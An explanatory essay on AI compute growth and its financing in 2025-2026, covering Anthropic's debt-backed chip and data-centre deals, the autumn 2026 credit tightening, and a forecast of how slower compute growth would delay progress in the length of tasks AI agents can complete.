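Abundant labour can also make additional chips more valuable. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a lab that already has ten times the labour would get about 9% more research from 10% more experiment compute, but less than 1% more from another 10% of labour. At an elasticity of 1, either would add about 5%. Tadepalli's argument suggests that labs respond by buying chips, so AI researchers may increase the demand for computing power. The people who decide which experiments get those chips would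 then be even more valuable than in 2025.

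## Can money speed up the build-out?

A lab that wants more computing power needs suppliers who can deliver it and investors who will pay for it. In April 2026, supply was the harder part. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported that even record capital spending by the biggest cloud companies wasn't buying enough computing power to meet demand. By October, money was getting harder to find too. *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) described growing "fear and exasperation" among the boom's lenders.

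A lab that needs chips within weeks can only win existing capacity away from other customers, as Anthropic did in 2026. Its compute spending rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). New capacity can't come online until factories, buildings and grid connections are ready, so money raised in late 2026 will mostly pay for computing power that arrives around 2028.

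### Is growth in computing power slowing?

Epoch AI's growth rates seem to disagree.

| Measure | Yearly growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| World AI computing capacity | 3.3-fold | Since 2022 |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | Since 2023 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold | Recent years |

Epoch AI presents the 3.3-fold figure, which has a range of 2.7 to 4.1, as growth in the world's total capacity. But it got the figure by fitting a trend to quarterly chip sales, which is also what the 2.5-fold figure measures. The two rates differ mainly because they cover different years. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. One year like that followed by two at the later rate gives an average of

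(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) ≈ 3.3-fold a year.

Sales growth therefore slowed after 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since then, but they aren't statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

When growth in chip sales slows, growth in the world's total stock of chips takes longer to slow. If yearly sales go from 1 unit to 6, 15 and 37.5, the total goes from 1 to 7, 22 and 59.5. Sales grow 2.5-fold in each of the last two years, but the total grows 3.1-fold and then 2.7-fold. Sales figures also include chips that don't yet have a building to run in, so if electricity runs short, sales can keep growing for a while after usable capacity has started to fall behind.

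Growth in the two labs' compute spending, which shows no slowdown, is a poor guide to how fast the industry can add capacity. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that Anthropic's bill rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In a normal year a dollar buys about 30% more computing than the year before, so fourfold growth in spending would buy 5.2 times as much. In 2026 rents rose instead, and part of Anthropic's extra spending only covered higher prices. The two labs' spending can also grow faster than the world's chip sales as long as other buyers give up part of their share.

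Even when chip sales grow more slowly, the amount of work that chips can do can also grow faster than sales. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### How Anthropic borrowed for a gigawatt of chips

In November 2025 Anthropic announced it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026), a case study by Campbell Hutcheson, traces how lenders came to supply nearly all of the $50 billion, much of it before Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly in 2026.

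The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than 1 gigawatt of Google's AI chips. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, together with Blackstone and several global banks. They lend to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal, which buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, with around $24 billion due to be released by summer 2027. The amount they have at risk therefore grows roughly in line with the equipment they could sell if Anthropic stopped paying.

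The debt has three parts, called tranches, with different claims on the money.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to absorb part of the loss if Anthropic defaults. Broadcom can then take over the lease or have the racks sold. The proceeds go to the A1 and A2 lenders first, and Broadcom covers any shortfall they still have, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The B lenders get only what is left.

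If Anthropic defaulted with all $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $20 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would collect that $20 billion plus $10 billion from Broadcom, and the B lenders would get nothing. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would recover $2 billion of their $4.5 billion. Even if the racks were worthless, the A1 and A2 lenders would lose only about $1 billion.

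Lenders in the B tranche charge 2.75 percentage points more than those in A2, a difference of $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this difference as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because the A2 lenders also benefit from being repaid first.

#### The buildings

Lenders have provided another $15.2 billion for five data centres to house the chips, with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. At each site a separate company borrows the money, builds the data centre and rents it to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

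At Lake Mariner, one of the sites, the developer TeraWulf has committed to fund finishing the buildings, and Fluidstack has signed an initial ten-year lease. If Fluidstack fails to pay, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay to end it. In return for this promise, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. The site's $3.2 billion of debt still carries 7.75% interest, two percentage points more than the A2 tranche. Epoch AI suggests that lenders worry about construction delays and the limits of Google's support.

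Anthropic gained some speed from this arrangement because its five projects draw on developers who already had permits, equipment and grid connections. It didn't have to wait for one company to secure all of these at one site after another. Money can shorten the wait this way only while sites that already have them are available.

### Why the lenders agreed

Epoch AI concludes that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Anthropic did not need $50 billion of its own because lenders accepted its promise of future payments, and companies that profit from chip sales were willing to back much of that promise. Some investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backing.

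The lenders were taking a large risk on Anthropic's growth. If the lease repays the whole $34.5 billion over five years at an average interest rate of about 6%, Anthropic has to pay

$34.5 billion × 0.06 ÷ (1 − 1.06⁻⁵) ≈ $8.2 billion a year.

That was nearly all of its annualised revenue when it announced the plan. By May 2026 its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, and the same payments would have taken about 17% of it. OpenAI's revenue grew too. Epoch AI (2026) puts the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

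The case study has some limits as evidence. It examines deals that closed, so it can't show how many others lenders turned down. The guarantees will also be hard to repeat on a much larger scale. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of chips by 2028. With as much backing per gigawatt as in the first deal, Broadcom would have to promise up to

20 × $29 billion = $580 billion.

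The real figure would be lower, since Broadcom's exposure to each deal shrinks as the lab makes its payments, and other suppliers could share the burden. But a more basic weakness of the guarantee is that Anthropic is most likely to default if demand for AI collapses, which would also hurt Broadcom's own sales just as lenders asked it to pay.

### The autumn of 2026

Until 2026 the biggest technology companies could pay for most of their data centres with money from their other businesses. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists a June forecast that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Once that happens, they have to fund any further growth in spending from savings, borrowing or new shares, and outside investors have much more influence over the pace of construction.

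Investors became more cautious at about that time. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, an industry newsletter, that AI companies worldwide issued $113 billion of debt in June but only $23 billion in September. One or two huge deals can distort a single month's total, but interest rates also rose. Blakeley (2026) reports in *The AI boom is running out of credit* that yields on the safest data centre bonds rose from under 5% at the start of the year to nearly 7% in November. Blakeley adds that bank analysts expect such bonds to become much harder to sell as yields approach 8%.

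Two extra percentage points of interest on $34.5 billion come to $690 million a year, about 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic could afford that, but it is a bigger problem for a small developer whose only income will be rent from an unfinished building.

Even large companies ran into difficulty with financing. *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) reports that OpenAI lowered the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after investors had committed about $11 billion. The ratings agency S&P changed its outlook for Meta's credit from stable to negative, and a large European bank said it was close to the most it could lend to the technology sector. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, warned that capital could become the biggest constraint on AI. His company had just backed $30 billion of Anthropic's debt, so he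 was well placed to know how willing lenders were.

Investors had good reasons for their doubts. Ma cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of the decade to justify their investments, but will earn at most $3.6 trillion from AI. Anthropic's growth had also slowed. Its revenue rose by $6.8 billion between the first and second quarters and by $5.2 billion between the second and third. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, infers from quarterly totals that monthly revenue barely grew from July to September. Lenders had been counting on very fast growth.

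#### Unfinished buildings and nervous lenders

Construction delays were one reason lenders hesitated. In *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, Bryant (2026) reports that half of the large data centre projects announced for 2026 had not started construction, and that companies that had never built one were responsible for almost half of the planned American capacity. Morgan Stanley analysts expected developers to have about a third less electricity through 2028 than they would need to run all the chips sold in that period.

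Delays can cost lenders and landlords a lot of money. Nscale, a London start-up, has a $44.6 billion contract to supply Anthropic with computing power, and Anthropic may be able to cancel it without penalty if Nscale delivers late. At Project Jupiter in New Mexico, where a gas pipeline has had trouble getting permits, Oracle issued a legal notice that could protect it from the cost of delays, though Oracle still seems to owe some payments to the project's financiers.

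A shortage of money is therefore hard to separate from a shortage of electricity. A lender who refuses to fund a data centre without a grid connection is responding to a physical limit, even if the developer sees it as a lack of money. Money from other lenders wouldn't get that developer connected any sooner.

#### The fall in technology shares

Shares in the biggest cloud companies fell sharply that autumn after their earnings reports showed they still planned to spend heavily, according to Ma. A handful of them were on course to invest $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, and the Wall Street veteran Ed Yardeni asked whether there was enough capital to fund everyone's plans. Shares in smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave were already collapsing in mid-October. Blodget points out that these companies had borrowed tens of billions of dollars, assuming that demand for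 AI computing power would keep growing extremely fast.

A fall in share prices makes new money more expensive to raise, though it doesn't directly stop construction. A company whose shares have lost a quarter of their value has to issue a third more of them to raise the same amount. This matters for Meta, which had announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares. Meta said in a filing that it wanted to raise money "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market".

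#### What is left of the case study

Most of these events happened after the period Epoch AI studied and involved weaker borrowers. Microsoft still raised $25 billion of debt that autumn, and SpaceX closed $40 billion. Analysts at Bank of America judged in late October that there was still plenty of capital for companies with good credit ratings and for projects backed by suppliers. Anthropic's deals fit that description well. Ma and Bryant mostly describe smaller fundraising, higher prices and delays, not cancelled contracts.

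Epoch AI's outlook for later deals has been less accurate. It expected that if the first loans performed as planned, more institutions would lend, and financing would become cheaper and available in larger amounts. Within three months, borrowing was more expensive and lenders were more selective, although no one had reported Anthropic missing a payment.

Anthropic will need those lenders again. According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, the company's November filing lists more than $895 billion of planned spending, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. Spread over a little more than four years, that is roughly $107 billion a year, compared with about $40 billion at its third-quarter rate. If the spending takes the same 58% of revenue as compute did in that quarter, Anthropic needs

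$107 billion ÷ 0.58 ≈ $185 billion of revenue a year,

or 2.7 times what it was earning in the autumn. It has grown by more than that in every recent year, but lenders can no longer assume it will continue.

Rubio-Licht also reports a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter and blames it largely on computing costs. Computing can't explain most of that loss, because Anthropic's entire compute bill was $9.9 billion. Its operating loss was $567 million, so most of the net loss must come from items outside its ordinary business. The net loss is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic can pay its rent.

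In 2025 and early 2026, the strongest AI companies could borrow faster than suppliers could build. By late 2026 finance had probably become the tighter limit for smaller cloud companies and inexperienced developers, while the labs and their largest partners were still waiting mainly for chips, buildings and power. Because labs rent much of their capacity from these smaller companies, if a bank refused one of them a loan in October 2026, a lab could have less computing power in 2028.

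### How much a slowdown would delay AI agents

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. METR, where Becker works, measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR found that the time horizon at 50% reliability doubled every seven months for software tasks.

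Their model has two parts. A system's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and so on its methods as well as its training compute. Methods improve at a rate that depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments, and on how hard new ideas have become to find. If training and experiment compute grow together, the model reduces to

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth).

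OpenAI's research and development compute had grown at nearly the same pace as the time horizon, which doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving compute's growth rate means it grows √3.3 ≈ 1.8-fold a year. The time horizon would then double every 14 months.

For future compute they used OpenAI's own spending forecast from September 2025, in which growth continues at about the old pace until 2028 and then slows. Compared with a continuation of the old trend, the model gives these delays:

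| Length of task | Reliability | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |

Longer tasks and higher reliability are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due a year later would arrive one year late, and one due in 2032 would arrive four years late.

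#### The assumption behind the delays

The model's main assumption is that only compute limits the search for better methods. This rules out a feedback loop in which AI researchers keep improving AI on a fixed stock of chips. The team made this assumption partly to keep the mathematics simple, and they say their results hold only until such a loop begins. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. Halving compute growth would then reduce time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

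The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families provide a test of another part of the theory, because each contains models of different sizes trained with the same methods. If the theory is right, time horizon should rise with training compute in a straight line on a logarithmic chart, with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after correcting for the unusual ratio of data to parameters in some models. The line flattened slightly for the largest models. If the flattening is real, extra compute brings diminishing returns, and the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

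This test supports the link between training compute and longer tasks, but it can't show that compute drives the discovery of new methods. Anything else that grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, such as the number of researchers or spending on data, would fit the historical trend about as well. The forecast also extrapolates far beyond the available measurements to month-long tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that most of the tasks behind its original estimates take people eight hours or less.

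#### The forecast and 2026

It is too early to check the delays, since the forecast has compute growth slowing only from about 2028. The model does make a rough prediction for 2026, however. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose about 1.6-fold from 2024 to 2025. Allowing for 30% more computing per dollar, that is 2.1 times as much compute. A different estimate starts from OpenAI's total computing power, which grew about 4.1-fold a year, and allows for research falling from 74% to 50% of spending:

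4.1 × 0.50 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 2.8.

Both figures are below the 3.3-fold trend, so under the model, the length of tasks that AI could complete should have taken between 8 and 11 months to double, up from 7. Instead, it kept doubling at least as fast as before.

This counts a little against the idea that only compute matters. The spending figures are rough, though, and cover one company, while the best models in 2026 came from several. METR's assessment of Anthropic is better evidence, because Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. If AI labour was the main reason, a compute slowdown would delay progress less than the model predicts. But if Anthropic was also running many more experiments, its record fits the model fairly well.

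OpenAI's plans have grown since the forecast. Its commitments to buy compute had reached $750 billion by September 2026, according to Parekh, and Anthropic's had reached $517 billion. If investors fund all of that, growth in compute may not slow in 2028 as the forecast assumes. But OpenAI had trouble raising even $20 billion that autumn, which suggests that the original schedule may be closer to what happens.
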